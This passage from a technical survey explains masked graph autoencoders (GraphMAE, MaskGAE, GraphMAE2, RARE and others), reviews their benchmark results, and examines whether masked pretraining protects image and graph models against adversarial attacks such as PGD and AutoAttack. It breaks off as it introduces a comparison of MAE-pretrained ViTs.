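GraphMAE drops the edges as a target and reconstructs features only. One training step goes as follows:

1. Choose a share of the nodes at random, often half, and replace the features of each with the same learned vector, the mask token. All edges stay in place.
2. Run a GNN encoder over the whole graph, including the masked nodes.
3. Replace the encoder's output at the masked nodes with a second learned vector. This is re-masking.
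4. Run a decoder, which is a single GNN layer, over the result.
5. Compare the decoder's output at the masked nodes with their true features, and adjust both networks and both vectors.

Re-masking has no counterpart in BERT. The earlier graph has three nodes in a line, with feature values 2, 4 and 9. If we hide the middle value by setting it to 0, and the encoder averages each node with its neighbours, its outputs are $(2+0)/2 = 1$, $(2+0+9)/3 \approx 3.7$ and $(0+9)/2 = 4.5$. The middle output already gives an estimate of the missing value, and a decoder could reconstruct the value from that number alone. Re-masking erases this output, so the decoder must use the 1 and the 4.5 instead. The encoder therefore has to produce representations of *visible* nodes that contain information about their neighbours.

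As with BERT, the mask token appears only during pretraining. Hou and colleagues tried BERT's two remedies for this mismatch. Leaving some selected nodes unchanged made the results worse, but giving some of them the features of another random node could help. They did this to 5% of the selected nodes on Cora and none on PubMed, a citation graph of medical papers.

### Scaled cosine error

For the comparison in step 5, GraphMAE ignores the length of the feature vectors and measures only the angle between them. With $x_i$ for the true features of node $i$, $z_i$ for the reconstruction and $M$ for the set of masked nodes, the scaled cosine error is

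$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\left(1-\frac{x_i^\top z_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}\right)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma\ge 1$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a node's true features are $(3, 4)$ and the decoder predicts $(6, 8)$, the squared error is $3^2+4^2=25$, but the cosine error is 0 because the vectors point the same way. Feature vectors vary a lot in length between nodes, and under squared error a few long vectors or extreme values can dominate training.

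The exponent $\gamma$ gives more relative weight to the nodes that the decoder reconstructs poorly. Suppose two masked nodes have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.2. With $\gamma = 1$, their errors are 0.1 and 0.8, so the harder node contributes eight times as much to the loss. With $\gamma = 2$, the errors become 0.01 and 0.64, which average to a loss of 0.325, and the harder node contributes 64 times as much. Hou and colleagues used $\gamma = 3$ on Cora, which would raise the factor to 512.

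### Which parts of GraphMAE matter

Hou and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time. The tasks are node classification on Cora, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, and whole-graph classification on MUTAG (188 small molecules) and IMDB-B (1,000 networks of film actors). All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Design | Cora | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv | MUTAG | IMDB-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GraphMAE | 84.2 | 81.1 | 71.8 | 88.2 | 75.5 |
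| No masking of input features | 79.7 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| No re-masking | 82.7 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 86.3 | 74.4 |
| Squared error | 79.1 | 73.1 | 67.4 | 86.3 | 74.0 |
| Decoder without message passing | 82.2 | 80.4 | 71.5 | 87.2 | 73.9 |

On all three node tasks, returning to squared error lowered GraphMAE's score more than removing masking did. On PubMed the drop was 8.0 points, which left GraphMAE only one point above the 2016 autoencoder that reconstructs edges. Masking alone therefore does not explain GraphMAE's success. The error measure matters less for MUTAG and IMDB-B, where each node's features are all zeros except for a single 1, which marks the node's type or its number of neighbours.

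The table also casts some doubt on the argument about low-dimensional features. If copying depended mainly on the encoder having more numbers than it needed, masking should have helped most on ogbn-arxiv, where the encoder had 1,024 numbers for 128 features. Masking helped least there, by 0.8 points, compared with 4.5 points on Cora, where the encoder had 512 numbers for 1,433 features.

The type of GNN in the decoder also mattered. The full version for node tasks uses a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. With a GCN decoder, accuracy on Cora fell to 81.3%, below the 82.2% of a decoder that used no neighbours. Training the model to predict edges as well did not improve results.

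### The best mask ratio depends on the graph

Masking only 10% of the nodes was usually too little for GraphMAE to learn much. On Cora, accuracy fell once the ratio passed 50%, while on PubMed and MUTAG GraphMAE still worked well with 70% to 90% of the nodes hidden. Hou and colleagues chose 50% for Cora and ogbn-arxiv, 75% for PubMed, and 25% for NCI1, which is a set of molecules like MUTAG.

They explain this by redundancy, as the MAE paper did for images. If a node has many neighbours, or neighbours much like itself, a few visible ones are enough to reconstruct it, so a low masking ratio makes the task trivial. If a node has few neighbours, a high ratio makes the task impossible. A paper in Cora has about four neighbours on average. For a paper with exactly four, the chance that all are hidden is 1 in 16 at a ratio of 50% and nearly 1 in 3 at 75%.

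The number of neighbours can't be the whole explanation, though. PubMed's papers have about 4.5 neighbours on average and ogbn-arxiv's have about 14, yet PubMed has the higher mask ratio. How closely neighbours resemble each other presumably matters too, so a mask ratio chosen on one graph may be wrong for another.

### Hiding edges: MaskGAE

Jintang Li and colleagues showed that edges can be a good target for classification, although GraphMAE's results might suggest otherwise, provided that the encoder does not see the edges to be predicted. Their model, MaskGAE, removes a large part of the edges, runs a GCN encoder over the remaining graph, and trains a decoder to tell the removed edges from random pairs of nodes. The loss is the one above, with the removed edges as $E^+$. As in MAE, encoding only the visible part also saves computation. A second small decoder predicts how many edges each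 node has lost.

Researchers have tried two ways of choosing which edges to mask. Edge masking removes each edge independently with 70% probability. Path masking starts random walks at 70% of the nodes and removes the edges along each walk. When only one edge is missing, a short detour often still connects its two ends, which makes the edge easy to guess. Removing a whole path removes some of these detours.

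#### The link to contrastive learning

Jintang Li and colleagues also offer a theory of why this works. An encoder with $k$ layers computes a node's representation from everything within $k$ steps of it. The neighbourhoods around the two ends of an edge, $U$ and $V$, can serve as two views of the same thing, like two crops of one photograph, if linked nodes tend to have the same meaning. The argument depends on this assumption, which is called homophily.

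Now consider the ideal decoder. It receives pairs of neighbourhoods, half of them from real edges and half put together at random, and must give the probability that a pair is real. Write $p(u,v)$ for how often two neighbourhoods occur at the ends of an edge, and $p(u)p(v)$ for how often they would meet by chance. The best possible answer is

$$h^*(u,v)=\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u,v)+p(u)\,p(v)}$$

If a pair of neighbourhoods occurs across an edge four times as often as by chance, the ideal decoder outputs $4/5$. The ratio $p(u,v)/\bigl(p(u)p(v)\bigr)$ can therefore be calculated from the decoder's output for every pair. The average logarithm of this ratio over real edges is the mutual information $I(U;V)$, which measures how much information one neighbourhood gives about the other. Many contrastive methods aim to maximise this quantity. With enough data and flexible enough networks, predicting edges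 is therefore a form of contrastive learning in which the graph supplies the matching pairs.

So far this applies equally to the autoencoders of 2016, which did badly. What masking adds concerns the part of the shared information that is useless. If $T$ is the label that a later classifier must predict, then

$$I(U;T) = I(U;V) + I(U;T\mid V) - I(U;V\mid T)$$

The last term measures the information the two views share that is unrelated to the label, and a larger value means a worse representation. In an intact graph, this term can be large simply because two neighbours have mostly the same surroundings, so the encoder computes similar representations from the same nodes. On Cora, the two-step neighbourhoods of linked papers overlapped by 63%. Edge masking reduced the overlap to 32% and path masking to 27%. On CiteSeer, a similar citation graph, the figures were 72%, 33% and 17%.

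The formal version of this second step is weaker than the first. The proof that the useless term grows with the overlap assumes that node features are independent of the edges and that the label depends only on the edges. In a citation graph, the words in a paper are related to the papers it cites, and Jintang Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can become trivial without independence. The measured overlaps and the accuracy of the finished model are better evidence for this step.

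#### Features or edges?

MaskGAE was clearly better at predicting missing edges. On Collab, a large network of scientific collaborations, it ranked 66.0% of the true test edges among the top 50 when scored against false ones. GraphMAE, with a decoder added for this task, reached 54.0%, and the 2016 autoencoder reached 47.1%.

MaskGAE and GraphMAE were much closer on node classification. MaskGAE with path masking scored 84.3% on Cora against GraphMAE's 84.2%, 83.6% against 81.1% on PubMed, and 71.2% against 71.8% on ogbn-arxiv. The old edge-reconstructing autoencoder reached only 74.9% on Cora in the same set of experiments. Hou and colleagues had blamed such models' poor results partly on too much emphasis on structure. MaskGAE has the same emphasis and classifies about as well as GraphMAE, so a larger part of the problem was probably that the older models' input included the edges they had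 to reconstruct. MaskGAE also has a different decoder and an extra target, so masking may not account for the whole nine-point difference on Cora.

GraphMAE masks features but leaves every edge in place, so its encoder learns to handle missing features. MaskGAE trains its encoder to handle missing edges instead, but its training doesn't include false edges. Attackers often add false edges, which is one reason why accuracy under attack needs separate tests, such as those on GraphMAE and the malware detector MaskDroid.

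### Moving the target into representation space

Both GraphMAE and MaskGAE predict parts of the raw data. Hou, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *GraphMAE2* that this is a weakness because node features, unlike pixels and words, are usually the output of an earlier processing step, and a model that learns to reconstruct them also learns their flaws. To test this, they compressed each node's features to 50 numbers, which blurs the differences between nodes. On PubMed, GraphMAE's accuracy fell by 2.2 points to 78.9%, while that of a GAT trained on labels fell by 1.0 point to 77.0%. GraphMAE was more sensitive to poor features but still more accurate.

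GraphMAE2 keeps the reconstruction of features and changes the training in two ways. It re-masks a fresh random set of nodes several times over, whether or not their input was hidden, and the decoder must reconstruct the features each time. This makes it harder to memorise accidental patterns in the features. The other change adds learned targets like iBOT's for images: from the masked graph, the encoder must also predict what a slowly changing copy of itself produces from the full graph. The total loss is

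$$L = L_{\text{input}} + \lambda L_{\text{latent}}$$

where both terms are scaled cosine errors and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the learned target.

Tests on very large graphs show what each part contributes. The nodes are 2.4 million products in ogbn-products and 111 million papers in ogbn-papers100M. The figures are accuracies of a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output.

| Model | ogbn-products | ogbn-papers100M |
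|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder with random weights | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| GraphMAE | 78.9 | 62.5 |
| GraphMAE2 | 81.6 | 64.9 |
| GraphMAE2 without random re-masking | 81.0 | 64.2 |
| GraphMAE2 without learned targets | 80.0 | 63.0 |
| GraphMAE2 without feature reconstruction | 76.9 | 59.2 |

Learned targets helped more than random re-masking, but only when used alongside the raw features. On their own, they produced an encoder that did worse than an untrained one on ogbn-papers100M, possibly because its representations had begun to collapse. Message passing achieves a lot by itself. On the same dataset, an encoder with random weights (first row) came within a point of GraphMAE, and SGC, which averages features over neighbourhoods without pretraining, beat GraphMAE with 63.3%.

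#### RARE and its kind of robustness

RARE, from Tu and colleagues, also uses both raw features and representations as targets. It splits the nodes into a visible and a hidden set and makes two copies of the graph, one where only the visible nodes keep their features and one where only the hidden nodes do. The main encoder processes the first copy, and a predictor uses its output to estimate the hidden nodes' representations. A second encoder computes the target representations from the second copy. A small decoder then turns the predicted representations into raw features, and the loss adds the error in representations to the error in features.

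The name stands for "robust masked graph autoencoder". Tu and colleagues use "robust" mainly to mean steadier training. The representations of masked nodes are supposed to be a more reliable signal than raw features, which can leave it unclear what a masked node should contain. They tested robustness on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles on computer science, by shuffling the features of 5% of the nodes, picked at random, before pretraining. They call the result "adversarial", but in the terms used here it is random damage, because the changes were not chosen to cause errors.

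RARE's accuracy was about 2.5 points higher than GraphMAE's on both the damaged graph and the original, so the experiment shows that RARE is more accurate, but not that damage lowers its accuracy less. GraphMAE's accuracy began to decline after about 400 rounds of training, while RARE's levelled off. GraphMAE also reconstructed the shuffled nodes with a lower error than the normal ones, and RARE did the reverse. Tu and colleagues infer from this that RARE is more robust against adversarial attacks, but showing that would need an experiment with an actual attack.

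### Do masked methods still lead?

By 2023, masked methods had the best published results on the three small citation graphs that most researchers used. The figures below are again percent accuracies, measured with a frozen encoder for every method except the supervised GCN. The figures for each masked method come from its own developers.

| Method | Type | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
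| GCN | supervised | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| DGI | contrastive | 82.3 | 71.8 | 76.8 |
| CCA-SSG | contrastive | 84.0 | 73.1 | 81.0 |
| GraphMAE | masked features | 84.2 | 73.4 | 81.1 |
| MaskGAE | masked paths | 84.3 | 73.8 | 83.6 |
| GraphMAE2 | masked features, learned targets | 84.5 | 73.4 | 81.4 |
| RARE | masked features, learned targets | 84.2 | 74.1 | 81.8 |

Most of the gaps between CCA-SSG and the masked methods are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. They can also depend on the encoder. GraphMAE used a GAT encoder, and with a GCN it scored 82.9% on Cora, below CCA-SSG's 84.0%, also with a GCN. MaskGAE's lead on PubMed looks more substantial, but Tu and colleagues list MaskGAE at 81.0% on PubMed and 82.6% on Cora.

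More recently, *NodeJEPA* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphMAE with five other label-free methods. All six were trained with the same three-layer GCN encoder on five graphs and ranked on each graph by the accuracy of a linear classifier. GraphMAE's average rank was 4.0. The contrastive-style methods BGRL and CCA-SSG each averaged 3.6, DGI averaged 5.0, and the paper's own two methods tied for first at 2.4.

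Both winning methods use a form of masking, so this result is not evidence against it. NodeJEPA hides the features of whole neighbourhoods and predicts only learned representations rather than raw features. Its targets come from the full graph, as in GraphMAE2. Extra loss terms keep the representations varied, which may explain why NodeJEPA works without feature reconstruction when GraphMAE2 did not.

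It is less clear how much hiding features contributes to NodeJEPA's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues gave the encoder the features that are normally hidden, accuracy went from 87.9% to 87.5% on Amazon-Photo, a graph of products that people buy together, and from 90.6% to 90.7% on a graph of physicists who write papers together. Both differences are well within the variation between runs.

GraphMAE's middling rank is not settled either. Zhang and colleagues used one configuration per method for all five graphs, which for GraphMAE meant a 50% mask ratio and $\gamma=2$, although its best settings vary from graph to graph. The largest gap was on Amazon-Computers, another co-purchase graph, where GraphMAE scored 70.8% and CCA-SSG 78.1%. In Jintang Li and colleagues' experiments on the same graph, GraphMAE scored higher than CCA-SSG, at 89.5% against 88.7%. Their classifier had labels for a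 tenth of the nodes, while Zhang and colleagues' had labels for 200 of 13,752. On clean data, then, masked feature reconstruction is one of several competitive methods, and which one scores highest depends on the encoder, the tuning and the number of labels.

### Molecules, tissue and the prospect of foundation models

A foundation model for graphs would be a single pretrained network that people could reuse on many graphs, as they reuse BERT on many texts. Feature reconstruction makes this difficult because it ties the encoder to one kind of feature. An encoder trained on Cora's 1,433 word indicators cannot accept ogbn-arxiv's 128 numbers as input.

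Chemistry is easier because the atoms in every molecule are described by the same few attributes. Before GraphMAE, a method called AttrMask already pretrained models on molecules by hiding some atoms and predicting their chemical element. Hou and colleagues pretrained GraphMAE on 2 million molecules and fine-tuned it on eight sets of tasks, such as predicting toxicity. The score was the probability, in percent, that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50. GraphMAE averaged 73.8, compared with 71.1 for AttrMask, 73.4 for the best contrastive method and 67.0 without pretraining.

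Yang, Thost and Ma (2025), in *Self-Supervised Learning on Molecular Graphs*, tested which design choices account for such gains by varying one at a time. Some newer methods choose the atoms to hide by their importance in the molecule, or train an extra network to choose them. Neither approach was consistently better than choosing at random, and some versions took two to four times as long to train. The prediction target made more difference. On seven sets of classification tasks, an ordinary GNN averaged 68.4 without pretraining, 70.1 after predicting the hidden atoms' elements, and 71.3 after predicting which larger chemical building block they belonged to. The abstract reports that richer targets helped most with graph transformers, in which every atom can exchange information with every other. Pretraining did not always help. On BBBP, where the task is to predict whether a molecule can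 pass from the blood into the brain, the GNN scored 67.7 without pretraining and no more than 65.4 with it.

Masking remains standard in pretraining on graphs. *Pre-training with Graph Transformers* (2026) considers five strategies for molecules. One hides 30% of the nodes, and others train on laboratory measurements or computed properties. *GrapHist* (2026) applies GraphMAE's procedure to tissue samples, with cells as the nodes. It adds one artificial node connected to every cell, so that information can pass between any two cells in two steps.

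### Graphs with low homophily

In some graphs, edges mostly join nodes of different classes. Fraudsters in a payment network, for example, may deal mainly with honest customers. Masked reconstruction needs a node's neighbours to be informative about it, but not necessarily similar to it. If nodes of class A always link to nodes of class B, a hidden node's neighbours determine its class. But an encoder that averages over neighbours blurs the difference between the two classes before the decoder can use it.

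Tu and colleagues describe a related problem with GraphMAE. When two hidden nodes of different classes share a visible neighbour, GraphMAE must reconstruct both from the same evidence, which makes their representations more similar. Such cases are uncommon in graphs with high homophily, where nodes that share a neighbour usually belong to the same class. Low homophily affects edge prediction more directly, because edge prediction treats linked nodes as two views of one thing, and MaskGAE's theoretical justification assumes that they have the same meaning.

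The comparisons above don't measure how much this reduces accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used only homophilous graphs and left the others to future work. One possible remedy is to change the encoder and keep the masking. *GrapHist* combines masked reconstruction with adaptive channel mixing, which lets each node balance the average of its neighbours, its difference from them, and its own features. Different types of cell often lie side by side in tissue, so an encoder that only averaged neighbours would lose much of what distinguishes them.

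## Why might learning from partial input help against an attacker, and why might it not?

There are several arguments for using masked training as a defence, most of them first made to explain why it produces good representations. Each has some support, but none covers an attacker who can choose the worst possible change.

### Evidence from many parts

In 2008, Vincent and colleagues reasoned that the stable structures in an image depend on evidence from many pixels, so a model should be able to recover them from only some of the pixels. They noted that people can recognise partly hidden objects. The argument for security is that a model able to infer any part of its input from the rest doesn't depend heavily on any one part, so an attacker gains little by tampering with one part.

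Masked autoencoders have some of this tolerance. In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) gave MAE 100 differently masked versions of the same image, and the representations all pointed in nearly the same direction. The early layers of an ordinary Vision Transformer mostly relate nearby patches, but MAE's attention spanned 80 to 120 pixels on average in every layer, even with nothing masked. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that heavy masking causes this, because an encoder that receives a quarter of the patches can't rely on close neighbours. After fine-tuning, accuracy stayed stable over a wide range of blur, and when they hid the patches the model attended to most. Hiding those patches is a harder test than random masking, but it only removes information, as blurring does.

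A classifier that spreads its evidence over many pixels can still give the right answer when most of them are missing, but an attacker may be able to change that answer by altering every pixel slightly or a few pixels a lot. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 784 pixel values by 0.1 and adds up the results, and its answer is correct if the total is positive. Every pixel has a value of 0.005, so the total is 0.392. If we set 588 pixels, three quarters of them, to zero, the total is still positive, at 0.098. But an attacker who lowers every pixel by 0.01 brings the total to $-0.392$. If pixel values can go as low as $-1$, the attacker can also make the total negative by setting just four pixels to $-1$, because those four contribute $-0.4$ and the other 780 contribute only 0.39.

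### Pulling inputs back towards typical data

Vincent and colleagues also gave a geometric argument. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values and lie near a lower-dimensional surface called a manifold. Random damage usually moves an image off this surface, so a network that learns to undo the damage learns to move the image back. If an adversarial perturbation also moves an image off the surface, reconstruction might remove the perturbation.

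Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, made this precise for autoencoders that learn to remove Gaussian noise, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, under squared error. When the noise is small, the best possible reconstruction is

$$r^*(x) \approx x + \sigma^2\, \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the data. The added term moves $x$ in the direction in which the density rises fastest.

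For example, suppose the data are Gaussian, with variance 1 along the manifold and 0.01 across it, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. The best reconstruction multiplies a deviation in a direction with variance $v$ by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$, so it halves a push across the manifold but keeps 99% of a push along it. An attacker who stays close to the manifold therefore loses very little of the perturbation. Training cannot prevent this, because movements along the manifold are the differences between one realistic image and another, and the network must preserve them to reconstruct anything.

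The encoder and decoder also make the correction together, but most developers discard the decoder after pretraining. The argument therefore supports purification better than it supports masked pretraining alone.

### Shared features or fine detail?

A third argument extends the case for high mask ratios. Qi and Shah warn that an easy task lets a network succeed using low-level features. If so, a harder task should favour features that many parts of the input share. The theory by Medina Moreira and colleagues supports this in a simple case, because their masked objective does not reward capturing noise that is specific to one coordinate.

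However, their theorem doesn't include an attacker. It assumes a linear autoencoder, Gaussian signals and noise, and an exact average over all masks, and it guarantees only some minimum alignment with the shared signal. If a linear encoder computes $r^\top x$, where $r$ has length 1, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by $\varepsilon$, whatever direction $r$ points in. Finding the shared signal can move the classes further apart relative to that shift, but it doesn't make the encoder less sensitive.

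Shared features can also be fragile. Fine texture often continues across an image, so a model can use it to predict hidden pixels and must reproduce it to reconstruct the image faithfully. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) attributes MAE's sensitivity to adversarial noise to its reliance on such medium- and high-frequency detail. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, GraphMAE's low error on shuffled nodes also suggests that a model may reconstruct its input accurately partly because it has fitted the corruption well.

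Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, raise a more general objection, that standard pretraining losses, including reconstruction error, constrain an encoder's Jacobian only indirectly. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each input, so it determines the effect of small input changes. Chung and Kim estimated its effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the output responds, for 26 pretrained encoders. With the same base-size Vision Transformer, the effective rank was 27.9 for MAE, 20.9 for BEiT, 17.1 for a network trained on labels and 16.3 for the contrastive MoCo v3. This suggests that pixel reconstruction leaves an encoder responsive to many kinds of small change. It doesn't show that MAE is easier to attack, because effective rank doesn't measure how strong the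 responses are.

### Expected and worst-case robustness

The training program draws masks at random, whereas an attacker looks for the most harmful change. The two situations correspond to different quantities. For an input $x$ with label $y$, a model $f$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, they are

$$\text{expected: } \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{worst-case: } \max_{\delta \in B}\, \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y)$$

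where $B$ is the set of perturbations within the budget and $D$ is a probability distribution over that set. The expected loss can't exceed the worst-case loss, but it can be far below it. If one permitted change in a thousand fools a model, a random change fools it 0.1% of the time, while an attacker who can find the right change always succeeds.

Robustness to random perturbations is easily confused with robustness to an attacker. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) defines a graph model's vulnerability as the probability that a perturbed graph within the budget shifts the model's output by more than a set threshold. One of the paper's lemmas states that a limit on this probability also gives worst-case robustness. The proof observes that the worst-case perturbations are a subset of the permitted ones, so a perturbation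 can't be more likely to be both worst-case and successful than to be successful at all. That is true of perturbations drawn at random, but an attacker chooses them deliberately, so the limit doesn't establish worst-case robustness.

A step in another of their proofs is more useful, because it covers every permitted change to the node features of a graph convolutional network with $L$ layers:

$$\text{change in output} \;\le\; \varepsilon \,\hat{w}\, \prod_{i=1}^{L} \lVert W^{(i)}\rVert$$

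Here $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the $W^{(i)}$ are the weight matrices, and $\hat{w}$ measures how many paths through the graph carry a change to any one node. If the right-hand side is below the threshold, no feature attack within the budget can succeed. Smaller weights and sparser graphs lower the right-hand side. Abbahaddou and colleagues therefore constrain the weight matrices directly, which ordinary masked pretraining does not do.

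*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares random and worst-case noise for ordinary classifiers. If the boundary between classes is flat, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to cause an error, where $d$ is the number of input values. The same holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. The factor is 28 for 784 pixels, as in the earlier example of random and chosen pixel changes, and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker with only partial control can close most of this gap. If the attacker can search only a random subspace with 1% of the input's dimensions, the perturbation needed is about 10 times the minimum.

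Training on random damage can still help against an attacker. Close to $x$, a smooth model is approximately linear, so its response to a small perturbation, random or adversarial, scales with the length of its gradient, $\lVert g\rVert$. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions typically shifts the output by about $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ if its direction is random, and by up to $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$ if an attacker chooses it. Training that shrinks the gradient reduces both shifts. But training on random noise penalizes the gradient only weakly, because the squared shift the noise causes is only about $1/d$ of the attacker's.

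### Deletion and insertion

Masks delete information, while attackers often add it. Take a node in a graph that averages the signals of its four neighbours, each of which is $+1$. Hiding two neighbours leaves the average at $+1$, and so does hiding three. If an attacker instead connects the node to five false neighbours with a signal of $-1$, the average becomes

$$\frac{4 \times (+1) + 5 \times (-1)}{9} = -\frac{1}{9} \approx -0.11$$

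and the node's apparent class changes. Tolerance of deletion therefore does not imply tolerance of insertion. With only three false neighbours, the average would have stayed positive, at $1/7 \approx 0.14$.

Five extra edges are a lot for one node, but in Cora they would increase the total number of edges by less than 0.1%. An attacker allowed to change a certain share of a graph's edges can concentrate those changes on a few nodes, whereas random masking deletes edges across the whole graph.

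Some masked training may even make edge insertion more effective. A false edge between nodes of different classes exploits the homophily that Jintang Li and colleagues assume in their theory of MaskGAE. MaskGAE does train on false pairs of nodes, but only as negative examples for the decoder, so the encoder never passes messages along them.

Images don't have insertions in this sense. The usual pixel attack changes every patch slightly, so hiding 75% of an attacked image would still leave the perturbation in the other 25%.

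Masking at test time can remove what the attacker added. If an attacker adds five false edges to a graph and a program drops each edge with 90% probability, all five disappear from about 59% of the random copies. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) uses this kind of calculation to bound how far inserted edges can shift a prediction. The guarantee comes from the random deletions at test time, so masked pretraining does not provide it.

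### Theorems on masking and sensitivity

The closest results concern noise rather than blanks. Alain and Bengio showed that, for small Gaussian noise, the denoising loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert r(x)-x\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \left\lVert \frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial x}\right\rVert_F^2\right]$$

where the last term adds up the squares of all the entries in the Jacobian of the reconstruction $r$. Training with noise thus amounts to a penalty on sensitivity. The result assumes squared error, noise close to zero, and a network flexible enough that its reconstruction approaches the input as the noise vanishes. The penalty applies to the encoder and decoder combined and averages over the data, so it sets no limit for an individual image. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) recalls a similar equivalence for ordinary training with input noise, again under certain conditions.

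Hiding large parts of the input doesn't meet the condition that the noise be small. Vincent and colleagues made the same point about their own method, which destroyed a lot of the input's information. They wanted networks to fill in blanks, which requires more than being smooth.

Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, come closer to real masking. Their masks multiply every input value by a random number with mean 1 and variance $\kappa^2$. The average training loss then equals the loss of a smoothed version of the network, plus a penalty and an error term. They write the penalty in terms of the network's weights, but for small $\kappa$ it is approximately

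$$\frac{\kappa^2}{2} \sum_i \lVert x_i \odot \nabla f(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\nabla f$ is the gradient with respect to the input. Each sensitivity counts in proportion to the input value itself. Suppose $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$ and a training example is $(1, 0)$. The gradient is $(1, 10)$, but the penalty includes only the 1, because the second input is zero and multiplying zero by a random number changes nothing. Only examples in which the second feature is present discourage the large weight. This is the same asymmetry as in the graph example: masking what is there doesn't test how the model reacts to something new.

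The theorem covers a two-layer network that learns from labels with squared error, and only the first layer's weights change. The error term is small only if the masks seldom switch a hidden unit on or off. Kolomyaki and colleagues tested whether such training protects privacy by stopping outsiders from working out which records a model was trained on. Neither their theorem nor Alain and Bengio's gives a worst-case bound for an encoder such as BERT, MAE or GraphMAE.

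### From pretraining to use

Masked encoders usually receive complete inputs after pretraining. A classifier built on one can then rely on a few parts of the input, or on detail that an attacker can alter.

A frozen encoder keeps whatever stability it has. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves that, for a linear classifier on top of a fixed representation, the average increase in loss from an attack is limited by how far the attack can move the representation, scaled by the classifier's weights. For cross-entropy loss, an attack that moves no class score by more than 0.1 can raise the loss by at most 0.2. The result holds for any kind of pretraining, so masking helps only if it makes the representation more stable under attack. Fine-tuning changes the representation, so the original limit no longer applies. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean,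 complete inputs also doesn't reward tolerance of missing parts, so the network may lose it if fragile features predict the labels better.

### Predictions that experiments can check

A fair test compares models with the same architecture, training data and fine-tuning, and reports clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy. Otherwise a model that is simply more accurate can look more resistant. The arguments then predict different results:

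| Hypothesis | Comparison | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Masked pretraining spreads reliance across the input | Deletion against insertion or alteration | The advantage is largest against deletion |
| Reconstruction moves inputs back towards the manifold | Encoder alone against reconstruction before classification | Reconstruction helps more, but less against an adaptive attack that stays near the manifold |
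| A harder task favours robust features | Different mask ratios, with the rest of the design fixed | Robust accuracy rises with the ratio until too little context remains |
| Pixel targets preserve fragile detail | Pixel targets against tokens or learned features | Models with pixel targets are easier to attack |
| Random masks improve mainly expected robustness | Random damage against an adaptive attack | A clear gain under random damage shrinks or disappears under attack |
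| Fine-tuning removes the benefit | Frozen encoder against fine-tuned encoder | The advantage over other pretraining shrinks after fine-tuning |

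## Does masked pretraining make image models harder to attack?

Masked pretraining alone gives image models almost no protection. After ordinary fine-tuning, a strong attack can reduce their accuracy to nearly zero with changes too small to see, and MAE is easier to attack than a model trained only on labels. Masked pretraining helps more as a starting point for adversarial training.

### PGD and AutoAttack

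Most experiments on images use projected gradient descent (PGD), the stepwise attack that adversarial training also relies on. Each step moves every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x^k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^k), y)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. Suppose a pixel has the value 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the budget $\varepsilon$ is 4 and the step size is 2. If a higher value always raises the loss, the pixel goes to 122, then to 124, and stays there. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a weaker attack that takes only one step.

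PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as a badly chosen step size or a defence that makes the gradient uninformative. AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the nearest input that the model classifies differently. The fourth uses no gradients. It changes square blocks of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack.

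Researchers write pixel budgets as fractions of 255, and 4/255 is common for ImageNet. At 0.5/255, no pixel changes by more than half a brightness level. An ordinary 8-bit image file can't store a change that small, so the attacker has to alter the network's input values directly.

### MAE compared with other pretraining

Qidong Huang, Xiaoyi Dong and colleagues ran the main controlled comparison in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*. Every model was a ViT-B/16, the base-size Vision Transformer with patches 16 pixels wide. The three masked methods were pretrained with the same recipe for 800 epochs, or passes through the training images. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained models on ImageNet for 100 epochs without any defence and attacked them with 20-step PGD and with AutoAttack. All figures are accuracies in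 percent.

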